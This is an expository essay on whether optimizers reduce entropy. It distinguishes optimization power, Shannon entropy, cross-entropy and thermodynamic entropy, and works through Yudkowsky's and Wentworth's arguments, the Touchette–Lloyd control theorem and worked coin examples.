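# Do optimizers reduce entropy? Optimization power, Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy

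## What "optimizers reduce entropy" can mean

An optimizer is a process that steers some part of the world toward a narrow set of outcomes. Examples include a person sorting cards, a chess program and, on most accounts, natural selection. People who study optimization in the abstract often measure it in bits, by how improbable the outcome would have been without any steering. Physicists and information theorists both use the word "entropy" for logarithms of probabilities, so it is easy to go on to claim that optimizers reduce entropy. Alex Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022), a primer that grew out of research on optimization, gives "optimization is a decrease in entropy" in a footnote as the quickest summary, but immediately adds that this leaves out innumerable subtleties.

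The claim that optimizers reduce entropy can mean that the outcome was improbable beforehand, that an observer who knows the optimizer's goal can predict the outcome, or that a physical system has lost thermodynamic entropy, the quantity in the second law of thermodynamics, measured in joules per kelvin. For example, a deck of cards has 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a random shuffle has roughly one chance in 2²²⁶ of sorting it. Yet the sorted deck has the same mass and temperature as the shuffled one, and you couldn't tell them apart with a calorimeter. "Entropy went down" fairly describes the order of the cards, but the person who sorted them burned some sugar and warmed the room, so the total thermodynamic entropy of the cards, the person and the room went up.

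### From preferences to physics in one passage

Much later writing on the subject links back to *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that mixes the two meanings within a few lines. Yudkowsky takes an agent's preference ordering and a measure over possible outcomes, asks what share of outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent got, and measures in bits how small that share is. He then remarks that this amounts to calculating the entropy of a system relative to a preference ordering. At this point he still distinguishes it from thermodynamic entropy, writing that this entropy can easily decrease, which only means that things get better by the ordering.

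Next Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether it is at 0 or 1, and some operation forces it to 1. He notes that, by the second law, the operation has to dump one bit of entropy somewhere, for instance as a photon of waste heat radiated into the void, which nobody cares about. He then describes optimization (and life) in general as taking "physical entropy out of propositional variables that you care about" and dumping it into variables that you don't. So he starts the passage with a number that is unlike thermodynamic entropy and ends by treating it as physical entropy.

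Yudkowsky puts quotation marks around "entropy" when he writes that the universe's total goes down relative to the preferences, and he does not claim that anyone violates the second law. For the switch, treating this "entropy" as physical entropy is nearly legitimate. A switch in an unknown position has one bit of physical uncertainty, and a device that forces it to 1 without looking has to get rid of that bit. But the step does not generalize. When a person wants an ice cube melted and it melts, the preference-relative entropy falls even though the thermodynamic entropy of the ice rises. The bits that an ordering assigns to an outcome are a different quantity from the physical entropy that leaves the thing cared about, and the two happen to be equal for the switch. Yudkowsky also argues that the second law would forbid optimization altogether if preferences did not divide the world into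 things that matter and waste heat, but this argument too depends on the two quantities being equal.

### Surprisal and Shannon entropy

Surprisal belongs to a single event. An event of probability p has a surprisal of

−log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. In a short book that began as a course on Twitter, the mathematical physicist John C. Baez (2024) gives the example of three fair coins that land heads, tails, heads. The probability is 1/8, so the surprisal is 3 bits. The logarithm makes surprisals add when the probabilities of independent events multiply. Surprisal also depends on the probabilities somebody started from, as one of Baez's puzzles brings out: a trick coin comes up heads five times in a row, which carries no information for a person who knows the trick and 5 bits for a person who thinks the coin is fair.

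Shannon entropy is the average surprisal of a whole distribution:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A coin that lands heads two thirds of the time has a Shannon entropy of about 0.92 bits. For N equally likely outcomes, the formula reduces to log₂ N, which gives about 226 bits for the shuffled deck. The outcomes can be anything one can assign probabilities to, such as letters in a message or positions on a chessboard. Altair stresses that his abstract notion of entropy needs neither heat nor energy. His usual example is a Rubik's Cube, where specifying one of the possible arrangements takes about 65 bits. *Physics of complex systems* (2022) likewise says that Shannon's entropy exists for any probability distribution, while Boltzmann's concerns only the probabilities that occur in thermodynamics.

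Surprisal describes a single event, while Shannon entropy describes a distribution. A sorted deck has a surprisal of 226 bits under the distribution that a shuffle produces. The distribution of orders that a reliable card-sorter produces has a Shannon entropy of zero. People can therefore call the sorted deck both very improbable and perfectly predictable without contradicting themselves, because the first claim uses the distribution without the optimizer and the second uses the distribution with it.

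### Thermodynamic entropy and Gibbs entropy

Thermodynamic entropy is older than both. As Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* recounts, the German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word in 1865 while working through the French engineer Sadi Carnot's analysis of steam engines. It started as a quantity about heat, with no probabilities in it. If a body at absolute temperature T takes in a small amount of heat δQ reversibly, that is, so slowly and gently that one could run the process backward, its entropy changes by

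dS = δQ / T

Thermodynamic entropy is measured in joules per kelvin because its formula divides heat by temperature. The formula gives only changes in entropy. To find the total, experimenters take the entropy at absolute zero to be zero, warm the substance in small steps, divide the heat absorbed at each step by the temperature, and add up the results.

Gibbs entropy connects this to probability. A microstate is a complete physical description of a system: for a gas in classical mechanics, the position and momentum of every particle. A macrostate is a set of microstates grouped under a coarser description, such as all those with a given volume, pressure and temperature. Josiah Willard Gibbs assigned probabilities to the microstates and defined

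S_G = −k_B Σ p_i ln p_i

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and the sum runs over complete microstates. (In classical mechanics, where microstates form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.) If W microstates are equally likely and the rest impossible, this becomes Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, S = k_B ln W.

Gibbs's and Shannon's formulas are the same apart from the constant and the base of the logarithm, which is a large part of why they share a name. Claude Shannon developed his formula while working on cryptography and communication, and published it in 1948. In 1971, Myron Tribus and Edward McIrvine published an account of how he named it, based on a conversation Tribus said he had had with Shannon ten years earlier. In this account, Shannon considered "information" and then "uncertainty", until John von Neumann told him to call it entropy because statistical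 mechanics already used the function under that name, and because "no one knows what entropy really is", which would give him the advantage in any debate. Quanta Magazine says this "supposedly" happened, and that caution seems right for a recollection published 23 years after Shannon's paper.

### When the entropies agree

Shannon entropy, multiplied by a constant, equals thermodynamic entropy provided that the probability distribution is over complete microstates of a physical system and the system is in thermal equilibrium. *Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* treats thermodynamic entropy as the special case of Shannon entropy for a system in equilibrium with a heat bath, where the right distribution is the one that maximizes Shannon entropy at a fixed average energy.

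Jaynes (1965) works out the equilibrium condition in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*. Among all distributions over microstates that give the measured energy, the canonical distribution, in which a microstate's probability falls off exponentially with its energy, has the largest Gibbs entropy. Jaynes shows that for this distribution, changes in Gibbs entropy match changes in experimentally measured entropy term by term, including the effects of forces between particles. For every other distribution with the same energy, the Gibbs entropy is smaller than the measured entropy.

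Specialists disagree about which statistical quantity should be called entropy when a system is out of equilibrium. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) compare the Gibbs entropy, which belongs to a distribution, with a Boltzmann entropy, which belongs to an individual system and depends on its macrostate. The two have the same leading-order value for a large system in equilibrium, but they can differ away from equilibrium. Goldstein and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann entropy then corresponds to thermodynamic entropy and to the second law. Living things and running computers are not in equilibrium. Engineers usually treat such a system as many small parts, each close to equilibrium. This is an approximation, and anyone who quotes "the entropy" of an organism relies on it, even if they don't mention it.

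The requirement of complete microstates causes more trouble in practice, because nearly everything an optimizer cares about is a coarse description. Take a chess set. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so recording a position never takes more than 64 × log₂ 13, or about 237 bits. A full description of the same object would also give the state of every atom in the wood. The Shannon entropies fit together like this:

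H(microstate) = H(position) + average H(microstate, given the position)

A distribution over chess positions gives only H(position), and the last term is more than twenty orders of magnitude larger. The pieces are also not in equilibrium over positions, because thermal motion will never carry a bishop across the board. A distribution over house plans is even further from thermodynamic entropy, because most of the plans correspond to no actual building, so there is no physical object whose heat could be measured.

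The same sum helps with a dispute over whether the two entropies are equivalent. *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information* (2025) treats them as equivalent up to a change of units, and proposes measuring a material's entropy by the size of an optimally compressed description of its microstate. *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024) denies the equivalence, on the grounds that a system's Shannon information equals its thermodynamic entropy minus the average entropy of its microstates, which need not be zero. But "microstates" that still have entropy are not complete descriptions, and their average entropy is the last term of the sum above. The same paper gives an example from quantum mechanics in which the usual formula gives the entropy of a subsystem and omits the rest of the total. In both cases the distribution left something out, which is a good reason to insist on the condition but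 a weaker reason to reject the equivalence where the condition holds.

*Maxwell's Demon* (2026) also rightly warns against multiplying any amount of information by Boltzmann's constant and calling the result entropy. It then identifies thermodynamic entropy with information about momentum only, which is harder to accept because, in the standard formula for an ideal gas, entropy grows with volume even at a fixed temperature.

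### The size of one bit

Where both conditions hold, the conversion is

S = k_B ln 2 × H

so one bit corresponds to k_B ln 2, about 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. In the other direction, one joule per kelvin is about 1.045 × 10²³ bits.

A glass containing 250 grams of water holds about 13.9 moles, at 18 grams per mole. The tabulated entropy of liquid water at room temperature is about 70 joules per kelvin per mole, so the water in the glass has an entropy of about 970 joules per kelvin, or roughly 10²⁶ bits. Someone who knows only the water's amount, temperature and pressure would need that many yes-or-no answers, on average, to pin down its microstate.

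Baez makes the same sort of estimate for a license plate. Its seven characters, each a letter or a digit, carry about 36 bits if all combinations are equally likely, while the 150 grams of aluminum underneath contain about 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits. A chemist who dissolves the plate in acid can therefore ignore the writing. But Baez thinks the difference in scale has fooled people who say that information and entropy are unrelated. The 226 bits in the deck of cards are likewise real but negligible next to the entropy of the cardboard.

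### The second law and phase-space volume

For an isolated system, meaning one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, the second law states that thermodynamic entropy does not decrease:

ΔS ≥ 0

The second law says that entropy can't decrease in an isolated system, but part of a larger system can lose entropy. The inside of a refrigerator loses entropy whenever the motor runs, and the kitchen gains more than the inside loses. Visible order is also a poor guide to entropy. The physicist Carlo Rovelli told Quanta Magazine that as a student he shook a jar of oil and water, watched the liquids separate, and decided that his professors had taught him nonsense. He later realized that the separation releases energy into the motion of the molecules, so the total entropy rises even though the liquids look more ordered.

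Part of the explanation for the law is a theorem of mechanics. Picture a space with one axis for every position coordinate and one for every momentum in the system. Physicists call it phase space, and a complete microstate is a single point in it. If someone knows only roughly what state the system is in, the possibilities fill a region. Liouville's theorem states that this region keeps its volume as the system evolves, however much its shape changes. *Liouville's theorem and the second law* has a short derivation. Take a tiny rectangle with sides dq (position) and dp (momentum), and let E be the system's energy as a function of both. The equations of motion are

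dq/dt = ∂E/∂p and dp/dt = −∂E/∂q

Over a short time dt, Hamilton's equations multiply the position side dq of a small rectangle in phase space by 1 + (∂²E/∂q∂p) dt and the momentum side dp by 1 − (∂²E/∂q∂p) dt. The product of these factors is 1 to first order in dt, so the area dq × dp does not change.

Jaynes uses this theorem to derive the second law. An experimenter prepares a system in equilibrium with certain macroscopic values, such as pressure and temperature. The microstates compatible with those values fill a region of volume W₀, and each repetition of the experiment starts from a different point in it. The experimenter then changes something without letting heat in or out, say by moving a piston, and the system settles down with new macroscopic values. By Liouville's theorem, the endpoints also fill a region of volume W₀. For the experiment to give the same macroscopic result every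 time, all those endpoints must lie within the region of microstates compatible with the new values, so that region's volume W′ is at least W₀. Since entropy is k_B times the logarithm of the volume, it cannot have gone down. The Gibbs entropy of the exact distribution stays constant, but the volume compatible with the final measurements can grow, because it includes microstates that this particular experiment could never have reached.

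Jaynes adds the condition that the system starts in complete thermal equilibrium, and he shows why it is needed with Erwin Hahn's 1950 spin-echo experiments. In these, a collection of nuclear spins with no observable magnetization later became strongly magnetized by itself. Earlier treatment had arranged the spins in a way that macroscopic measurements did not detect. Anyone who computed an entropy from those measurements alone would have found a violation of the second law.

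An optimizer steers many starting points to few endpoints, as when every possible shuffle ends as the same sorted deck. The theorem implies that the complete microstates of an isolated system cannot converge like this. If the order of the cards converges, something else must spread out by at least as much, in practice the thermal motion of muscles and air. Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing an unknown bit, follows from the same constraint.

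### Six checks

Someone who reads that an optimizer has reduced entropy can put the statement through six checks, in this order.

1. Identify the quantity measured in bits, since a surprisal, a Shannon entropy and an optimization power can all carry that unit without being physical entropies.
2. Separate the optimizer's effect from what the environment would have brought about on its own.
3. Count the physical entropy of everything involved, including the optimizer, its fuel and its surroundings.
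4. Convert bits into heat only where they are bits about a physical system and the conditions for the conversion hold.
5. Ask whether the entropy in the statement depends on what an observer knows.
6. Check which way thermodynamic entropy moves when the optimizer reaches its goal, because some goals require it to rise.

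## Step 1: Identify the quantity measured in bits

An optimizer's effect, when given in bits, may be its optimization power, the fall in the Shannon entropy of the outcome, the fall in cross-entropy to a target distribution, or a change in thermodynamic entropy converted from joules per kelvin. These quantities can differ for the same process, and one can rise while another falls.

### Three formulas

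Optimization power needs a preference ordering and a baseline measure. Write P₀(y) for the baseline probability of outcome y. If outcome x occurs, then

OP(x) = −log₂ [sum of P₀(y) over all outcomes y at least as preferred as x]

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to quantify optimization, gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, where reaching the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Altair notes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that this is the surprisal of landing at least this high in the ordering. If a process produces outcome x with probability P(x), its average optimization power is ΣP(x) OP(x).

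It matters whether someone quotes the average or a total, because the total can grow without the optimizer getting stronger. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight states. It scores 3 bits on each attempt, and since bits add over independent problems, its total after two attempts is 6 bits. The commenter suggests keeping the word "power" for the expected score on one attempt.

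The fall in Shannon entropy needs no ordering. If P_start is the distribution of the state before the process acts and P is the distribution afterwards, the fall is

H(P_start) − H(P)

One could swap the best outcome with the worst and this number would stay the same. (The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which limits how far a controller can lower entropy given what it knows, concerns this quantity and not optimization power.)

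Cross-entropy needs a target distribution Q. An efficient code for outcomes that follow Q gives short codewords to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes, about −log₂ Q(x) bits each. Morse code does something similar when it spends one symbol on "e" and four on "q". If the outcomes really follow P, the average length of a codeword is

C(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

and a process lowers the cross-entropy by making outcomes with short codewords more common.

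### Ten coins on a tray

Ten coins lie in a row on a tray. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the row forms a binary number between 0 and 1,023. Someone wants that number to be as high as possible, so the 1,024 possible outcomes rank from all heads (rank 1) to all tails (rank 1,024). Unless someone intervenes, the truck carrying the tray will shake the coins thoroughly, so the baseline gives each outcome a probability of 1/1,024.

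For the cross-entropy, let the target distribution Q give probability 1/2 to the best outcome, 1/4 to the next, and so on. (These probabilities sum to 1 − 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.) The outcome at rank k has a codeword of k bits, so the cross-entropy is the average rank.

| Process | Average optimization power | Shannon entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, shake again | 1.4 bits | no change | no change |
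| Random start, always rank 1 | 10 bits | falls by 10 bits | falls by 511.5 bits |
| Random start, always rank 512 | 1 bit | falls by 10 bits | falls by 0.5 bits |
| Random start, even spread over the top 32 | 6.3 bits | falls by 5 bits | falls by 496 bits |
| All tails at the start, even spread over the top 32 | 6.3 bits | rises by 5 bits | falls by 1,007.5 bits |

Rank 512 is the row with one head followed by nine tails. Half of all outcomes are at least as good, so it has 1 bit of optimization power. Arranging the coins this way every time makes them perfectly predictable, so the Shannon entropy falls by the full 10 bits, as it does for all heads. Yet the average optimization power is lower than that of shaking the tray, because shaking sometimes produces a very good row. Altair notes in his draft that even the median state has one bit, and he isn't sure how he feels about that. He expects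 to rely mostly on "relative optimization", the difference in bits between an earlier state and a later one.

To spread the outcomes over the top 32, one turns the first five coins to heads and tosses the other five. The average optimization power is

(1/32) Σ log₂(1,024/k), for k from 1 to 32, which equals 10 − (log₂ 32!)/32 ≈ 6.3 bits

and 32 equally likely outcomes have a Shannon entropy of 5 bits. If the coins started in random positions, the entropy has fallen from 10 bits to 5. If everyone knew that they started as all tails, it has risen from 0 to 5. The optimization power is 6.3 bits in both cases, since the truck would have shaken the tray either way.

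Without the truck, the coins would have stayed at tails, so a natural baseline would give all tails a probability of 1. Any improvement would then have a baseline probability of zero and an infinite optimization power. The baseline measure and the starting distribution are therefore separate choices, although they often coincide in simple examples, and anyone who quotes a number of bits should state both.

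### Maximizing utility can raise entropy

The cross-entropy column comes from John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). Wentworth argues that optimizing a system means reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state in a particular encoding. His derivation does not show that optimizers reduce entropy, although the thesis is easy to read that way.

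Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and that a utility function u gives each of them a number, so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected u. Adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number leaves every choice the same. One can therefore turn u into a probability distribution,

Q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ 2^(αu(x))

for any positive α. Taking logarithms gives the length of each codeword,

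−log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x)

and averaging over the distribution P that the agent actually brings about gives

C(P, Q) = log₂ Z − α × (expected utility under P)

Nothing the agent does can change log₂ Z, so maximizing expected utility and minimizing cross-entropy are the same task. Wentworth then adds and subtracts the Shannon entropy of P:

C(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

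The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits one pays on average for encoding outcomes from P with a code made for Q. It is never negative. (The post prints P and Q the other way round in this term, which Leon Lang, who reviewed it, thought was a slip. He was right.)

Expected utility therefore rises whenever the sum of the entropy and the divergence falls, so the entropy can rise as long as the divergence falls by more. When the coins start as all tails, the entropy is 0 bits and the divergence is 1,024 bits. After someone turns five coins and tosses the rest, the entropy is 5 bits and the divergence is 11.5 bits.

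Even an agent with complete control doesn't necessarily lower entropy. If ten coins are known in advance to be all tails, the entropy is already zero, and turning them all over leaves it at zero. One commenter pointed out that an agent able to bring about any distribution would put all the probability on the best outcome, where the entropy is zero. That is correct if there is a single best outcome, but the entropy falls only if it was above zero to begin with.

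Another commenter, Sonata Green, wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so the better walls should take more bits to describe. Wentworth answered that one should then use an encoding that gives smooth walls even longer codewords. This preserves the equivalence, but this "description length" is then very different from disorder in the everyday sense, because a plain wall can have a longer description than an elaborate one if the person who built the code prefers elaborate walls.

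Any such problem can be rewritten so that the Shannon entropy never changes. Wentworth's example is a choice between setting a variable by a coin flip, which has 1 bit of entropy, and by a die roll, which has about 2.6 bits. Choosing the coin seems to reduce entropy by about 1.6 bits. But the problem can be rewritten so that both the flip and the roll always happen, the description of the world includes both results, and the agent only chooses which one to copy into the variable. The agent faces the same decision, but the entropy of the description is about 3.6 bits whatever it chooses. Whether an optimizer "reduced entropy" in this sense therefore depends on which variables the description includes.

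Wentworth also mentions thermodynamics as a case where the entropy cannot be reduced, so only the divergence can be. This agrees with Liouville's theorem for the complete microstate of an isolated system. It does not hold for a coarse variable such as the faces of the coins, whose entropy can fall by 10 bits while something else in the truck warms up.

Another problem with reading the cross-entropy as an amount of optimization is that α was arbitrary. With α = 1 and a utility that drops by one for each rank, going from a random row to all heads lowers the cross-entropy by 511.5 bits, though ten coins never have more than 10 bits of Shannon entropy. With α = 1/10, the same coins and preferences give a drop of about 51 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the general point that the extra bits of one action over another are the extra expected utility, on whatever scale the utility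 was written. The equivalence is mathematically sound, but we can't use its bits to compare two optimizers with different goals.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked how a utility without an upper limit, such as a wish for ever more paperclips, could correspond to a description length, which cannot go below zero. Wentworth replied that Z then becomes infinite in the limit, and every outcome takes infinitely many bits. Only the differences between outcomes are then meaningful, such as one taking 3 bits fewer than another.

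The cross-entropy term also appears in neuroscience. Wentworth guessed that Karl Friston had probably said all this already. Friston's theory of active inference describes organisms as keeping their observations close to what they expect. A commenter, mattmacdermott, compared the formulas and found the same term in Friston's "expected free energy", alongside another term for information gained. Despite its name, expected free energy is not measured in joules.

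### Objections to optimization power

Optimization power has drawn the most criticism of the three, beginning in the comments under the 2008 post, and much of it concerns the baseline. Altair imagines a rocket that brings samples back to Earth from another planet. The baseline could spread probability evenly over all the space around both planets, over every outcome that releases the energy in the fuel, or only over orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. Assuming more about the rocket makes its arrival less surprising, so it scores fewer bits. Similarly, if the coins are bent and land heads nine times in ten, all heads has a baseline probability of 0.35 and scores 1.5 bits instead of 10.

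In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic objected that to someone who knew everything, nothing would count as an optimizer. Altair replied that the baseline is how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes or on knowing that there is one. This seems to answer that objection. But another commenter doubted that anyone could find the right baseline. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and to include that in the baseline, one must already know what makes some things easier to get than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to quantify. Nobody in the exchange gave a general method, and in practice whoever calculates the bits picks a baseline that seems reasonable for the case.

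The score also depends on which outcomes one counts as possible. If one adds another 1,024 equally likely outcomes, all worse than all tails, all heads scores 11 bits instead of 10. A commenter on the 2008 post gave a more realistic example, a search for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Allowing programs of up to 10 gigabytes instead of 1 probably doesn't change the work involved, but if every program counts equally, it adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution. Another commenter proposed a Solomonoff prior, which gives longer programs exponentially less weight. Very long programs then hardly matter, but one has to choose a programming language in which to measure length.

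One can also inflate the score by choosing the ordering after seeing the result. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then declares that exact sequence to be the goal, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's post answers that something is worth describing as an optimizer only if a message naming its goal and strength shortens the description of what happens. Naming an arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, so the message saves nothing. By contrast, "as high a number as possible" is a short description that would also predict what happens on the next tray.

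Yudkowsky also claims that the score can be used directly in Bayesian updating, as evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter compared this to a well-known mistake with p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good has only a 1 in 1,024 probability of occurring by chance. A correct update requires the probability of the actual outcome both with and without an optimizer, but the formula for optimization power covers only the case without one.

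The best-known puzzles are about effort. Imagine an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star, to power an endless search of the universe for signs that it was tricked and the coin still exists. Since the coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway, the AI can score only about 1 bit. If the star is like the Sun and the shell gives off its waste heat at room temperature, that heat carries away roughly 10⁴⁷ bits of thermodynamic entropy per second, an amount unrelated to the AI's score.

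A commenter called Toby raised the opposite problem, an easy task with an enormous score. The task is to output 10 million bits so that no two neighboring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. (Yudkowsky calls this the alternating-bits problem, which doesn't match the wording but would also have two solutions.) Writing 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song scores less because it has far more solutions, although it is much harder for anyone who has to write a program for it. Yudkowsky replied that the bit task looks easy because a person finds a short program for it without noticing any effort. For a searcher that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed, the bit task would be harder than the song. He concluded that one should build the human notion of impressiveness out of optimization power and not expect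 the two to be equal.

The reply is consistent, but it means the bits don't measure difficulty for a real agent with real abilities. The commenter localdeity made the same objection to Wentworth. Typing 100 digits of one's choice narrows the possibilities by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, or 332 bits. Getting one's net worth to exactly a trillion dollars is much harder, but it narrows them by only about 40 bits, counting in whole dollars from zero to a trillion. With 10 heavy rocks and a wall of 100 pigeonholes, filling the bottom row and filling the top row each narrow the possibilities by about 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting.

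Wentworth answered that energy is scarce and has other uses, so a full account would include whatever else the agent could have done with it. Localdeity objected that a charged battery has few possible states and the waste heat it turns into has a great many, so including the energy can increase the total number of possibilities, and by an amount that has little to do with what the agent wanted. Both in effect agree that the 44 bits don't include the work of lifting, which shows up only after one adds the energy to the description.

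### Rival measures

An ordering of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count as more optimization when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The review tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then calculating the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. It replaces the optimization power with minus the logarithm of that share.

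This doesn't work, and the failure is worse than the review reports. When value is measured from the worst outcome, that outcome contributes nothing, so the second best of three always has a share of 1 and a score of 0 bits, however good it is. The scores for the best outcome are also odd. With three equally likely outcomes worth 10, 9.9 and 0, reaching the best scores about 1 bit. If the middle one is worth only 0.1, reaching the best scores about 0.01 bits, even though it is now the only good outcome.

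If one adds an outcome with zero probability and makes it worse and worse, the score approaches the ordinary optimization power, because the real outcomes all have nearly the same utility compared with the added one. The review claims instead that adding such an outcome can push the score as low as one likes. Its complaint is still fair, since an outcome that cannot happen shouldn't change the score.

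Measures based on utility tend to disappoint for a general reason. Suppose a measure is an average over outcomes, rises exactly when expected utility rises, and stays the same when the utility function is rescaled. Then it must be expected utility itself, with some convention for its zero and unit. A new measure has to give up one of these conditions. Scott Garrabrant, for instance, suggested giving up the average and using the smallest change to the baseline distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would do at least as well in expected utility.

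*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) discusses what one can do with an ordering alone. If each action has an outcome that is certain, one can compare the outcomes, though somebody still has to choose when to compare them. If actions are gambles, the ordering is not enough. Altair gives an example in the comments on the 2023 review. With five states ranked from A (worst) to E (best), the ranking alone cannot determine whether a 30 percent chance of B and a 70 percent chance of D is better than a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of E. Altair uses this to distinguish agents, which need a utility function to choose among gambles, from optimizers in general. He says natural selection never has to make such a choice.

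Averaging the optimization power, as in the table of coins, gives an answer, but the average amounts to a utility function that nobody chose. Always reaching rank 2 scores 9 bits, while an even chance of rank 1 or rank 3 scores higher, with an average of 9.2 bits. With a different baseline the gamble might not score higher, even though the agent's preferences are the same. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* objects that using the bits in this way means maximizing a reward, which loses the appeal of needing only an ordering. It makes the same objection to "counterfactual optimization", a measure that Altair introduced in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), because using that measure to choose among agents amounts to maximizing an expected value at some fixed later time.

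### Where heat would have to enter

Neither these proposals nor the three formulas they try to improve on use physical concepts such as temperature, energy or microstates. Optimization power takes an ordering and a baseline measure. The fall in Shannon entropy takes two distributions over whatever outcomes one has listed, and the cross-entropy also takes a target distribution. Every number in the table would be the same if the ten coins were gold, or if they were replaced by ten letters written in pencil.

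Thermodynamic entropy does depend on such things. Ten US one-cent coins, which are mostly zinc, have about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits of it at room temperature, and warming them by a thousandth of a degree adds about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. Turning them over by hand probably warms them by more than a thousandth of a degree, whether the row ends up at rank 1 or at rank 512.

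## Step 2: Separate the optimizer's effect from the environment's own

A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. If nobody knew where it would land, the Shannon entropy of its position falls by several bits as it settles, although nobody steers it. So even when a variable's entropy has fallen while an optimizer was at work, the environment may have caused some or all of the drop.

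A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gives the most exact sense in which a controller reduces entropy. It limits how much of the reduction can come from the information the controller has. Lloyd published an earlier version in 1989. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) is a short letter presenting the theorem, and their longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) has a simpler proof.

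### Blind and sighted policies

Let X be the state of a system before anyone acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. The dynamics are a fixed set of probabilities P(y | x, a), which give the chance of each final state for each initial state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the action, possibly with some randomness. Under a blind policy the action is independent of X, as when someone always does the same thing or tosses a coin to decide. Under a sighted policy the action depends on X at least a little. (Control engineers speak of open-loop and closed-loop control.) Mutual information measures how much it depends on X:

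I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

Here H(X | A) is the average entropy X still has once you know the action. The mutual information is zero for a blind policy and positive for a sighted one.

Now let M be the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can achieve under the given dynamics, from any starting distribution. The theorem states that for every policy and every start,

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ M + I(X; A)

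The ten coins from Step 1 start in random positions, and a person can only turn some of them over. In the dark, this can't reduce the entropy, because turning coins over only permutes the 1,024 possible rows, so M = 0. With the light on, the person can see which coins are tails and turn those over. The actions then carry 10 bits of information about the initial row, and the entropy falls by 10 bits, which is the most the limit allows.

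Touchette and Lloyd work through the case of a single bit and then make the sensor unreliable. If a person misreads one coin in ten, each coin has a 10% chance of ending up tails and keeps 0.47 bits of entropy. The ten coins together lose 5.3 bits, which again equals the information in the readings. This depends on each coin being equally likely to start as heads or tails. If each coin instead has a 90% chance of starting as heads, the same person still leaves it with a 10% chance of being tails, so its entropy doesn't fall, even though each action carries 0.21 bits about its coin.

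M covers whatever someone could do without looking, as well as the environment's own tendency to reduce entropy. *Proof Explained*, an online walk-through of the theorem, treats M as a measure of the environment's tendency, which fits the marble but not a person who wipes a whiteboard without reading it. Wiping turns every possible text into the same blank board, so the entropy of the writing may fall by hundreds of bits with no mutual information. The text would have stayed if the person had left the board alone. A fall smaller than M therefore doesn't show that the optimizer did nothing. To find out what it did, one also has to ask what would have happened without it.

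### The proof

The 2004 proof treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones. Pick one action a, and look only at the occasions on which the policy takes it. On those occasions the initial state follows the distribution P(x | a), and the result is the same as if a blind policy that always takes a had started from that distribution. The fall in entropy therefore can't exceed M:

H(X | a) − H(Y | a) ≤ M

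Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each of them, gives

H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ M

Learning the action cannot, on average, make anyone less certain about the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A). It follows that

H(Y) ≥ H(X | A) − M

and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ M + H(X) − H(X | A) = M + I(X; A)

The distribution P(x | a) usually differs from the one the policy started with, so M has to be the maximum over every starting distribution. The letter from 2000 mentions only the largest decrease that open-loop control can obtain, which a reader could easily take to mean the largest decrease from the same starting distribution.

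### A five-bit guessing game

*Proof Explained* illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string too. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise the output is the computer's string. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy.

The best a blind player can do is always enter the same string, say 11111 (anything except 00000 works equally well). The output 00000 then has probability 2/32, the output 11111 never occurs, and the other 30 strings have probability 1/32 each:

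H(Y) = (2/32) log₂ 16 + (30/32) log₂ 32 ≈ 4.94 bits

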